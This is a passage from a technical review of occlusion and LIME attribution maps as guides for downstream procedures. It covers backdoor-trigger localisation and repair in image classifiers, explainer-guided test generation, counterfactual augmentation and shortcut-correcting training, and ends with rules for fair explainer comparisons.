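When the marked area and the trigger have equal size, an IoU of $J$ means that the explainer found a share of

$$\frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

of the trigger. On this rough conversion of the averages, the prior raised the share from 56% to 58% for BadNet and from 75% to 78% for TrojanAttack. The gain is small, but it is notable that a prior with no overlap at all could help. The reconstructed BadNet pattern lay close to the trigger without touching it, and Zhao and colleagues spread its importance to neighbouring pixels before they used it.

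BayLIME's marked pixels were also closer to the trigger than LIME's. Their average distance from it, as a fraction of the image diagonal, was 0.178 for BadNet and 0.049 for TrojanAttack, compared with 0.212 and 0.072 for LIME. Neural Cleanse, which supplied the prior, was closer still, at 0.121 and 0.011, so whether it or BayLIME looks better depends on the measure.

The test was easier than a real defence, in which the defender doesn't know how many pixels to mark. Zhao and colleagues also made it easier by replacing LIME's usual segmentation with squares of 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 pixels, because such squares are common in triggers. They didn't repair the images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gain of two or three percentage points would help a defender remove more triggers.

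A related task is to find the part of an image that an attacker has altered to fool a network without a backdoor. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) made 608 altered images from 112 of their own photographs, changing a single region in each until the Inception v3 network labelled it "wolf spider". They compared the pixels in LIME's top 1 to 20 superpixels with an equal number of pixels from gradient saliency and guided backpropagation. The methods were ranked by overlap with the altered region, with 1 as the best rank. LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and gradient saliency 2.58.

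That design favours LIME somewhat. An algorithm that groups pixels by colour chose the altered regions, so they were compact areas of the kind that superpixels describe well. But LIME used a different segmentation algorithm, which Göpfert and colleagues point out made a perfect score almost impossible. They also note that pixels outside the altered region can support the new label. Their ranks compare the explainers with each other but don't measure whether even the best one was good enough to guide a repair, and occlusion was not among the explainers ranked.

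The largest trigger-based benchmark of this kind also leaves the comparison open, because it tested nine gradient-based explainers and excluded LIME and occlusion as unreliable and computationally demanding. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured the share of the trigger that an explainer finds within a fixed number of pixels. They also checked whether a repair restores the true class's score as well as lowering the attacker's, since a repair could remove the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. Their repairs also used pixels from the clean original.

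Yang and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Lin and colleagues for not ensuring that the trigger alone changes the prediction. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* adds that backdoored networks also respond to patterns other than the planted one. If half of a trigger is enough to produce the attacker's label, a map that marks only that half may be faithful and still get a low IoU. Conversely, Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels left outside it still produced the attacker's label.

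### Repair without the original photograph

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, built a defence called TRIM that works without the clean original and needs only the classifier's predictions:

1. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and set aside any that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since they are probably the main object or the background.
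2. Replace one remaining segment at a time with inpainted content and classify the result.
3. Flag the segment if the predicted label changes.
4. Inpaint all the flagged segments together in the original image and classify it once more.

This is essentially occlusion with segments instead of patches and an inpainted fill, except that it records whether the label changes instead of how far the score drops. With ResNet-50, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.94% to 3.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.45% to 5.06% on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The ImageNet-10 rate was low to begin with partly because one of the five attacks worked only 10.46% of the time without any defence. An attack counts as failed once the classifier stops giving the attacker's label, even if the new label is wrong, so these figures are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' repair rates, which require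 the correct label.

The defence reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 91.89% to 85.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.58% to 76.81% on ImageNet-10. This loss can't be seen when the repair uses original pixels. In a photograph without a trigger, TRIM may flag any small segment that decides the label, such as the husky's head, and paint over it. Raising the size limit for segments increases this risk because TRIM then tests more of the real object, but lowering it can exclude the trigger. On ImageNet-10, the remaining attack success rate was 10.5% with a limit of 10% of the picture, about 3% with limits of 20% or 30%, and 10.6% with no limit.

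TRIM also inherits occlusion's difficulty with duplicated evidence. If either of two triggers is enough to produce the attacker's label, inpainting one leaves the label unchanged and TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a dominant trigger can conceal a weaker one this way. TRIM stores features of the segments it has examined so that it can recognise a known trigger in later images, but this doesn't help if neither trigger has ever been flagged. In their test with two triggers, the attack's success rate still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. Hiding one trigger must usually have changed the label, so the test probably contained few images in which either trigger was enough. LIME's random masks sometimes hide both triggers, so LIME could in principle find such a pair, as it found the two areas of snow. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM only with other defences and didn't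 try a different explainer inside it.

The hardest case in their tests was a trigger whose pattern changes with each image, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time on CIFAR-10. Speed is also uncertain because their figures conflict. They report 5.87 seconds for one inpainting with Stable Diffusion and about 51 segments per ImageNet-10 image, which would take about five minutes per image, but elsewhere they report about 7 seconds for inpainting those segments. Reusing stored results reduces the work, with only 28% of segments needing inpainting after 1,000 images. A simpler inpainter took 0.02 seconds per segment, but they used it only for the low-resolution images.

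Other current defences repair the image without an attribution map. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares against two of them. ZIP blurs or otherwise degrades the whole image and restores it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. SampDetox adds light noise everywhere and heavier noise where it detects a visible trigger, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Neither can inherit an explainer's errors, but both alter clean parts of the image. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, the average attack success rate after ZIP was still 35.23% on CIFAR-10 and 42.61% on ImageNet-10.

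No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison of occlusion and LIME on newer networks. The direct evidence on how the two methods guide trigger removal therefore still comes from three convolutional networks, the newest from 2015, and from repairs that used pixels no defender would have.

LIME can also be used to check whether a defence worked. *DeepSweep* (2020) removes the effect of triggers by retraining the network and transforming its inputs, without using a map to find them. It then shows LIME maps of face photographs for two attacks, which marked the trigger before the defence and the face afterwards. This is encouraging, but the later maps would look the same if LIME had missed a trigger that still worked. Adding the trigger to a few hundred fresh photographs and counting how many the network gives the attacker's label tests the defence without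 relying on an explainer.

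## Guiding test generation, data augmentation and training

Removing a trigger from an image takes one map, but a test generator or training procedure may compute maps for thousands of images, often again after every change, so the computation needed for each map matters more.

### Changing an input until the classifier fails

A test generator looks for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so that its developers can study the failures. The tool in *XMutant* doesn't edit pixels directly. It edits a simpler description of the input, which may be the words of a film review, the control points of the curves that draw a handwritten digit, or the control points of a road in a driving simulator. Each round has four steps:

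1. Compute an attribution map of the current input.
2. Turn the scores on or around each word or control point into a weight.
3. Pick one word or control point at random, with higher weights more likely.
4. Change it and run the system on the new input.

The baseline, an earlier tool called DeepJanus, makes the same kinds of change but picks the place and direction at random.

Only the film-review experiment used LIME. It started from 174 reviews that the classifier had correctly labelled positive or negative. Each round either replaced a word with a synonym or added a synonym after it, as in changing "promptly" to "promptly and quickly". The table shows the share of reviews that the tool turned into failures after a given number of rounds.

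| Rounds | Random choice | SmoothGrad | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| 50 | 21% | 41% | 60% | 64% |
| 80 | 29% | 51% | 70% | 74% |
| 100 | 32% | 56% | 76% | 76% |

LIME found nearly as many failures as integrated gradients, with a gap of seven reviews after 50 rounds and none after 100. *XMutant* rejects LIME for test generation only because it was slower. With the gradient methods, the tool remained more efficient than random choice even counting the time to compute the maps.

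SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much worse, but it may not have ranked the words badly. Its scores show only how strongly a word influences the prediction, while those from LIME and integrated gradients also show the direction, which let the tool add synonyms only to words that counted against the current prediction. Occlusion would also give signed scores, using one forward pass per word, but the experiment didn't include it.

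The text experiment provides little evidence about LIME on images. A review is already divided into words, and LIME can delete a word without replacing it. On a photograph, LIME's errors come largely from the segmentation and from the fill that replaces hidden segments, neither of which the text experiment involved.

For images, the study used 1,977 handwritten digits and three gradient-based explainers, including Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. In one version, the tool used the explainer's map only to choose which control point to move, and moved it in a random direction. In the other, the tool moved the point towards the centre of the surrounding high-scoring pixels. The table shows the share of digits that the classifier got wrong after 200 and 1,000 rounds.

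| Explainer | Map chooses the point | Map chooses point and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 24% / 78% | 77% / 99% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21% / 77% | 74% / 99% |
| Integrated gradients | 27% / 82% | 60% / 92% |
| None (random choice) | 15% / 70% | – |

Integrated gradients was the best of the three explainers when the procedure used the map only to choose the point, and the worst when it also used the map to choose the direction. The ranking of explainers therefore depends on how the procedure uses the map, even with the same digits and network.

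Most of the gain came from the direction of the moves, and some of it may have little to do with the explainer. Suppose a digit has 13 control points and the tool moves each about 15 times in 200 rounds, by a random distance of up to 1.2 units. A point would end up about 9 units from its start if the direction stayed the same, but only about 2.7 units away if the directions were random, because the moves would partly cancel. A blank map with equal scores everywhere would also give each point a fixed target, the centre of the pixels around it. The study doesn't report such a control, so its results don't separate the effect of the map's content from the effect of moving points steadily in one direction.

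In the driving experiment, which used 55 roads, the Grad-CAM++ map seemed to help the tool choose where to bend the road but not which way. After 15 rounds, the car had left the road in 95% of cases when the tool bent the road towards the side with more attribution, and in 93% when it bent the road towards the side with less. When the tool chose both place and direction at random, the figure was 65%.

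Ten people who looked at a sample of the misclassified digits from the digit experiment recognised the original digit only about 70% of the time. In the other cases, the tool had changed the digit so much that the old label may no longer have been right, so the classifier was not necessarily wrong. A faithful map may make this more likely, since the strokes that determine the classifier's answer are often the ones that distinguish a 3 from other digits. People recognised the original digit even less often in the images produced by random choice.

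With LIME's default of 1,000 masks, a search of 1,000 rounds would need up to a million forward passes per digit. Occlusion with a 4-pixel patch and a stride of 2 would need 170,000. Recomputing the map only every 20 rounds would cut both figures by 95%, but the search would then use a slightly outdated map between updates. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would make the search much worse.

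### Hiding the evidence a classifier relies on

Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use it for classifiers that recognise an object by only one part, such as a swan by its head, and fail when that part is missing. Their method, SS-CA (Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation), finds that part, weakens it in the image and trains the classifier on the altered image with its original label.

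To find the part, they adapt LIMA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Despite its name, LIMA isn't a version of LIME and fits no surrogate model. It divides the image into regions and looks for an order in which revealing them restores the class score as quickly as possible. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the regions in that order, $|s_j|$ is the area of a region, $A$ the area of the image and $S_j$ the set of the first $j$ regions, LIMA maximises

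$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{|s_j|}{A}\, f(S_j)$$

This is close to the area under the curve in the insertion test. Trying every order is impossible, so LIMA builds the set greedily, adding whichever region helps most at each step.

SS-CA changes the goal. It picks a rival class $c$ from the classifier's other high-scoring classes and searches for regions that turn the prediction from the true class $y$ towards $c$ when hidden. Write $f(S)$ for a score with only the regions in $S$ visible and $f(\bar S)$ for the score with those regions hidden. The search maximises

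$$\lambda_1 \left[ f_c(\bar S) + 1 - f_c(S) \right] + \lambda_2 \left[ 1 - f_y(\bar S) + f_y(S) \right]$$

The second bracket adds two effects from the snow example, that of removing a region from the full image and that of adding it to an empty one. This sum detects duplicated evidence, which occlusion misses. For the classifier that needs either area of snow, the bracket is (1 − 0.9) + 0.9 = 1.0 for the front snow and (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 = 0.2 for the dog. For the classifier that needs both areas, the values are (1 − 0.1) + 0.1 = 1.0 and again 0.2. Like LIME, the search identifies the snow in both cases but doesn't show whether the classifier needs one area or both.

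It also takes a lot of computation. With 50 regions and 20 steps, the program would try 50 candidates in the first step, 49 in the next and so on, for a total of 810. Each candidate needs two masked copies, which makes 1,620 forward passes, more than a default LIME run. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by augmenting only at intervals during training and limiting the number of altered images per batch. They report 1.54 times the ordinary training time for SS-CA, 1.79 times for LIMA and 1.25 times for Grad-CAM.

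The program then replaces the chosen regions with a mixture of 50% a low-frequency version of the image, which keeps only gradual changes of colour, 25% a blurred version and 25% the image's mean colour. It uses the altered copy only if the fill has reduced the true class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class and the classifier still gives the right label. These copies have a weight of 0.03 in the training loss.

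The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Training | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 71.44% | 31.63% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.57% | 31.72% |
| LIMA | 71.78% | 32.03% |
| Grad-CAM with a rival class | 71.80% | 32.18% |
| LIMA with a rival class | 72.35% | 34.77% |
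| The same, with the mixed fill | 77.14% | 49.67% |

On ImageNet-1K, changing the explainer from Grad-CAM to LIMA added 0.21 points, or 0.55 points in the versions with a rival class. The mixed fill added 4.79 points, which is 84% of the full method's gain of 5.70 points. On ImageNet-R, the fill's share was 83%. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the full method gained less, 3.24 points. The fill accounted for only about half of that gain, and LIMA beat Grad-CAM by 2 points in the rival-class versions.

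These shares depend on the order in which Chen and colleagues added the components. They never combined the mixed fill with Grad-CAM's regions or with random regions. If random regions with the mixed fill reached 76%, the explainer would contribute almost nothing, and if they reached 72%, the fill would help only in the regions LIMA finds. The fill also affects which copies the program accepts. The program discards a copy if the classifier changes its answer, which happens more often with a harsh fill than with a mild one.

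The 18-point gain on ImageNet-R needs confirmation. It is surprising because the CLIP experiment kept the image encoder fixed, trained only a linear layer on top of it, and gave the extra images little weight. When Chen and colleagues trained whole networks, a vision transformer gained 2.48 points on ImageNet-1K, while ResNet-101 lost 0.08 points on ImageNet-1K but gained 1.63 on ImageNet-R.

SS-CA also uses no human judgement. For the classifier that recognises wolves by snow, a faithful map marks the snow, and the altered copies teach the network to use the wolf. For a classifier that already uses the wolf's head, an equally faithful map marks the head, and training on wolves with blurred heads could teach it to use the snow. An explainer that wrongly marked the head for the first classifier would have the same effect. Testing on photographs of wolves without snow would reveal the problem,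 but accuracy on ordinary test photographs might rise.

### Why occlusion and LIME are rare inside a loss

Other training procedures let a person say where the evidence should be. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, write the general loss as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X\big)$$

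The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the penalty for a mismatch with the person's explanation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In a method called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), the person marks the irrelevant pixels with a mask $M$ and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \big( M_n\, \text{expl}_\theta(X_n) \big)^2$$

so only attribution on those pixels costs anything.

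Training needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, which can be computed for both occlusion and LIME. An occlusion drop is the difference between two network outputs, and both have gradients. Each LIME coefficient is a fixed linear combination of the network's scores on the masked copies, because the masks, the kernel and the ridge penalty don't depend on $\theta$, so it has a gradient too.

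The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Training on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs processes about 38 million images. Computing an occlusion map with 170 passes for each image would take 6.5 billion forward passes, and LIME with 1,000 masks would take 38 billion, each followed by a backward pass. LIME also needs a segmentation, which the program has to transform or recompute whenever training randomly crops or recolours the image.

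Fewer masks would save time but introduce a bias. If $\hat w$ is a LIME coefficient estimated from $n$ masks, $w$ its true value and $\sigma$ the surrogate's typical error, the average of the squared penalty is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w^2] = w^2 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, a region without any influence adds as much to the penalty on average as a coefficient of 0.04 estimated without noise. Training can lower this part of the penalty only by lowering $\sigma$, which means making the network respond more weakly or more additively to masked images. Because the penalty squares the estimated coefficients, their sampling noise doesn't cancel over many steps but consistently pushes the network toward such responses, which nobody intended.

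Gradient-based maps need far fewer computations than occlusion or LIME. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used Grad-CAM to train classifiers on chest X-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality. Their penalty is the share of an abnormality's strongest attribution that falls outside the boxes radiologists drew for it. Because Grad-CAM is computed from gradients, training with this penalty requires gradients of gradients. They computed these for a convolutional network, but for three transformers they treated Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants.

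At full strength, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 for the convolutional network and from 0.05–0.10 to 0.40–0.57 for the transformers. Mean average precision, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.004 and +0.069. But Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to guide training and to measure the result, and they warn that the better alignment isn't direct evidence of causal faithfulness. They trained each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of the small changes in classification.

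Occlusion can be added to a training loss with little extra computation by covering one random patch outside the object at each step and penalising the squared change in the class score. This takes one additional pass per step, and over many steps the average penalty is the same as for the full set of patches. The network learns to give the same output whether or not the patch is covered, which is almost the same as training on images with parts of the background covered.

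Another option is to train a second network to produce the map in a single pass. *From Attribution to Action* rewards such a network for finding a mask $M(x)$ that keeps the true class's score high when only the masked-in part is visible and low when only the rest is visible:

$$f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big) \rightarrow 1$$

The classifier then learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask, and training alternates between the two networks. No one has to draw masks by hand. But the mask covers whatever the classifier uses, so if the classifier already relies on snow, the best mask marks the snow and the penalty reinforces that reliance.

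To show that mask quality matters, the study added noise to everything outside the mask and measured accuracy. All five classifiers tested were more accurate with the learned masks than with masks from the Segment Anything Model, which can outline the scenery around a dog instead of the dog. Part of that advantage arises because the masking network was trained to preserve the class score. The method also outperformed six others on photographs from new sources, which is better evidence that it didn't usually reinforce such shortcuts.

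### Correcting examples instead of maps

CAIPI, which Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting introduced in 2019, uses LIME to guide data augmentation rather than adding it to the loss. The classifier labels an image, and a person checks the label and its LIME explanation. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, such as snow in the background, the person marks it as irrelevant. The program then adds copies of the image to the training set, with the snow altered but the same label, and retrains the classifier. LIME only has to run on images that a person inspects, and training needs no gradients through it.

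CAIPI can inherit LIME's errors when LIME misses a region that influenced the prediction. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves but a mean-colour fill hides the snow's influence, LIME marks the wolf, the person approves the explanation, and CAIPI adds no corrected copies to the training data. Wrongly marking an irrelevant region, such as a patch of sky, does less harm because a person can recognise the mistake, and copies with different skies are harmless training data.

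Friedrich, Kersting and colleagues compared corrected examples of this kind with five methods that change the loss. They classify each method by how it selects images, explains predictions, obtains feedback and revises the classifier. They used images of digits and clothing with a small square in the corner that indicated the class during training but not in the test. The last column shows how many percentage points each method gained over no correction when the feedback covered only part of the square.

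| Method and its explainer | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Gain with partial feedback, digits / clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | – |
| Corrected examples (LIME) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 6.7 / 3.4 |
| RRR (input gradients) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 19.6 / 24.2 |
| RRR-G (Grad-CAM) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 9.5 / 12.4 |
| RBR (influence functions) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 17.2 / 16.0 |
| CDEP (contextual decomposition) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 17.9 / 16.8 |
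| HINT (Grad-CAM, rewards right regions) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 17.7 / 21.0 |
| Trained without the squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

With complete feedback, a classifier trained with corrected examples nearly matched or exceeded the accuracy of one that had never seen the squares. The typology lists LIME as the explainer, but the feedback came from the known positions of the squares, and every training image had a correct mask, so LIME can't be credited with this success. The experiment shows how well corrected examples can work when someone has already found the shortcut.

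The results for partial feedback are more relevant to a program that takes its corrections directly from LIME. When the copies still contained part of the square, the gain fell from 20.0 to 6.7 points on digits and from 29.4 to 3.4 on clothing. A superpixel that covered only half the square would have much the same effect. As in trigger repair, marking too little is worse than marking too much, provided the object stays visible. Masks in arbitrary places changed accuracy by only +0.3 and −1.2 points, so misplaced corrections were mostly wasted effort.

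Corrected examples also needed much more feedback than RRR, which overcame the shortcut after a few dozen corrected images. On real photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are a known shortcut, no method raised accuracy, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the data contain other shortcuts. In the clothing results, HINT gained 21.0 points with partial feedback but nothing with complete feedback, which is odd. Small differences in this comparison are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

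LIME was also used as an evaluator there, with each map scored by how strongly it highlights the corner that holds the square (lower is better). On digits, LIME's score fell from 59.8% without correction to 36.9% with corrected examples and 32.1% with RRR. Input gradients gave 0.0% for RRR, which had trained on input-gradient maps. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods overfit to their own explainer. On this dataset, however, both corrected classifiers were as accurate as one trained without squares, so they can hardly have drawn a third of their evidence from the square. Some of LIME's remaining attribution was probably an error, and an auditor who relied on LIME alone would have rejected two classifiers that no longer had the fault.

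### When the maps improve more than the classifier

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether guided training changes what a classifier uses or only what its maps look like. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and asked the classifier to name the garment. In the training data, one of three shortcuts gave away the answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images:

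- a coloured square in the upper left corner;
- a background whose subject matched the garment's class;
- a colour tint over the whole picture.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer. They treated the outline of the garment as the correct explanation and used it in four penalties, each in a different way. Here $x_e$ is the image with everything except the garment replaced by the mean colour, $x_u$ is the image with the garment covered, $\xi$ is the normalised attribution map and $E$ is the garment mask.

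| Objective | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy of $f(x_e)$ and $y$ | Classifier must recognise the garment alone |
| Uncertainty | divergence of $f(x_u)$ from equal probabilities | Classifier must be unsure without the garment |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi \odot (1 - E) \rVert_1$ | Map must be dark outside the garment |
| Alignment | $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ | Map must match the garment's shape |

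Sufficiency and uncertainty alter the training images, while invariance and alignment constrain the saliency map, which in this study was the plain gradient of the class score.

The main test used images in which the shortcut matched the class only by chance. Altering the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, and nearly all of that improvement came from sufficiency. Sufficiency worked best against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the garment removes both. It helped less against the tint, which also colours the garment. Constraining the maps raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but it increased the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points, much more than sufficiency did.

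Even the 1.6 points may be a slight overestimate. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shortcut-free test, which favours strengths that scored well by chance. However, they used five random seeds for each strength and ten for the unguided baseline.

They also measured directly what the classifiers used by showing them only the garment or only the shortcut. Sufficiency gave the clearest shift from shortcut to garment. Part of that shift is automatic, because the garment-only test images have the same plain background as the images used in sufficiency training. The accuracy test avoids this problem by using ordinary backgrounds, and its results agree for the square and the strongly correlated backgrounds.

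A gradient map can improve without a matching change in the network's behaviour because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the corner square has ten colours, one for each class. The network could learn a response that is flat around each colour and jumps between them. The gradient on the square would then be close to zero and the invariance penalty would be low, but the square would still decide the prediction. Covering the square would reveal this dependence. Dembinsky and colleagues don't test this mechanism, but it fits their results.

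Occlusion and LIME were among the six explainers that they used to examine the trained classifiers. Occlusion hid patches of 12 by 12 pixels with a stride of 8, and LIME used about 32 superpixels and 256 masks. Both filled the hidden parts with the mean colour and explained the logit of the predicted class. The results for these two were:

- **Agreement with the garment mask.** Occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved more weakly and less consistently than the three gradient-based explainers, whose maps resemble the one that the penalties constrained.
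- **Faithfulness, ResNet-18.** Both started with scores that were often already high, which left little room for improvement. Most of the gains went to gradient-based maps.
- **Faithfulness, vision transformer.** Scores rose more often, particularly where occlusion, LIME or SHAP had started low, but no objective was consistently best.

Agreement may have improved less under occlusion and LIME because the classifiers' behaviour had changed less than their gradients, or because the two methods were too coarse or noisy to detect a real change. The accuracy and garment-only tests support the first explanation, since constraining the maps had only small, inconsistent effects on both. Noise could still matter, because the agreement measure adds up absolute values, so random errors in the background count against the map. If the surrogate's error is 0.4, each coefficient has a standard error of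 0.05 with 256 masks. With 25 background superpixels that have no influence and 7 garment superpixels with coefficients of 0.3, all of equal size, noise alone would put about a third of the attribution outside the garment.

The faithfulness measure runs the deletion test twice, removing the most important parts first and then removing them last. The score is high if the prediction changes early in the first run and late in the second. On strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy and shifted the ResNet-18 towards the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six explainers, including occlusion and LIME. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the map of a bad classifier can be very faithful. If one small square decides the answer, an explainer only has to find that square. A classifier that uses the whole garment is harder to explain with one score per region, because its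 evidence is spread over many places and some of it is duplicated.

The fill colour also complicates the comparison. Sufficiency trains the network on images with mean-colour backgrounds, and occlusion, LIME and the main version of the faithfulness measure all fill with the mean colour. The guided network, unlike the baseline, has therefore seen large mean-colour areas during training. A second version of the measure, which adds random noise to the pixels instead, gave similar overall results, so the fill is unlikely to explain all of the results.

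### How much the guiding explainer mattered

Dembinsky and colleagues took their four objectives from VisFIS (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which combines them. Ying and colleagues compared several explainers as the guiding signal and found that the plain gradient did best, though they described the differences as modest. They also argued that a map's agreement with human annotations should accompany better predictions only if the map is faithful. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, combining the objectives wasn't reliably better than using them individually. It often reduced accuracy on images that still contained the shortcut, although some of that loss is expected when a classifier stops using the shortcut.

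Friedrich and colleagues' results are less reassuring for clothing. RRR and RRR-G apply the same kind of penalty to the same masks, but RRR uses input gradients as its explainer and RRR-G uses Grad-CAM. On clothing, accuracy was 89.4% with input gradients and 78.6% with Grad-CAM, a gap of nearly 11 points. On digits, the gap was only 1.4 points. One plausible reason is that Grad-CAM's coarse map blurs the boundary between a small corner square and the picture next to it. Some of the gap may also come from tuning, since the strength of the penalty has to be set separately for each explainer.

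## Testing whether a guided procedure inherits the errors

Averaging reduces the random errors in attribution maps but not the systematic ones, such as a bias from the fill. A simple example shows how much this difference matters to a guided procedure.

Suppose a program deletes the region of the husky photograph with the highest score on its map. The true scores are 0.30 for the front snow and 0.25 for the back snow, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimated gap between the regions averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. The gap is negative about 24% of the time, and the program then deletes the wrong region. Averaging the scores over ten runs first reduces this error rate to about 1.3%.

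Now suppose the fill resembles snow and lowers the front snow's score by 0.10. The estimates centre on 0.20 and 0.25, and the program deletes the wrong region about 76% of the time. Averaging ten runs raises this to about 99%, because it reduces the random error that sometimes led to the right choice.

In general, if $\Delta$ is the true gap, $b$ the bias against the better region, $\sigma$ the noise in each score and $k$ the number of runs, the chance of a wrong choice is

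$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left( -\frac{(\Delta - b)\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the figures above, this gives:

| Bias against the front snow | Wrong choice, one run | Wrong choice, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 44% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 99% |

A bias smaller than the gap still makes averaging less effective. With a bias of 0.04, reaching an error rate of 1.3% would take 250 runs instead of 10. With a bias of 0.10, occlusion would choose the wrong region every time because it has no sampling noise.

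Real fills can cause this kind of bias. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight fills and found that filling each superpixel with its mean colour hid less information than using a single colour throughout, especially when the image had many segments. Dividing the photograph more finely to get a sharper LIME map can therefore increase the bias as well as the noise.

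Whether a score is biased also depends on what it should measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value that is unbiased if the hidden features are independent of the rest. Independence isn't sufficient, because for the classifier that needs only one of the two areas of snow, each area has an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.4, even if the two areas occur independently in photographs. For a program that will delete only one region, 0 is the right score because it measures the effect of that deletion.

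### What weakens or strengthens inheritance

Checking a proposed change on the real classifier can stop an error in the map from reaching the result. The test generator in *XMutant* does this in every round by running the system on the altered input, so a bad map mostly just adds rounds. In the snow example, the program could replace each region with bare ground, measure both drops and delete the region with the larger drop. The check needs a different fill from the map, because the same snow-like fill would produce drops of 0.20 and 0.25 again and confirm the mistake.

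Acting on several top-ranked regions also helps. A program that deletes both areas of snow doesn't have to rank them correctly, although it removes more of the picture. This drawback didn't show up in Lin and colleagues' trigger experiments because the repair restored the original pixels.

Pooling many images works like averaging many runs. If each of 101 photographs supplies one vote between the two regions, a wrong majority is practically impossible when each vote is wrong 24% of the time and practically certain when each is wrong 76% of the time. But pooling can overcome a bias that affects only a minority of the images. If the fill resembles the snow in 30% of the photographs, the average error rate is about 40%, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time.

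When a guided procedure makes a single irreversible choice, the full error carries over to the result, and a series of such choices compounds it. Even without bias, if each of five independent choices is right 76% of the time, all five are right only about 25% of the time.

A training loop can make the problem worse because the network adapts to the map's errors. Suppose a penalty squares the attribution on the snow, and the map always shows the front snow's attribution 0.10 too low. The penalty is then smallest when the network's true reliance on the front snow is 0.10, because the map shows zero there. The penalty would even push a network that didn't use the front snow towards using it. If the back snow has no such bias, the classification loss can also shift the network's reliance from the back snow to the front. Computing a new map after each step doesn't help, because every new map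 has the same error.

### Running an explainer swap

The explainer swap measures all these effects together. A fair swap follows seven rules:

1. Keep the classifier, the images and the rule that turns a map into an action the same.
2. Give each explainer the same number of forward passes. On a 224 by 224 image, the fair opponent for LIME with 1,000 masks is a 32-pixel occlusion patch with a stride of 7, which has 841 positions.
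3. Tune each explainer on a separate set of images. Try equally many settings for each, and choose by the procedure's result, not by how the maps look.
4. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds for the explainer and the procedure. If the procedure trains a network, vary the training seed too.
5. Include a random map, made by shuffling each explainer's scores among its own regions.
6. Include a ground-truth map.
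7. Measure the outcome without using an explainer.

The third step compares each method at its best. To find out whether the difference comes from how occlusion and LIME summarise their results, the experimenter also needs to compare them using the same regions and the same fill. Otherwise, an apparent advantage for LIME may come only from its use of superpixels. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) reports that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice among explainers that mask the image. Its experiments, also described in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), used ImageNet and three convolutional networks.

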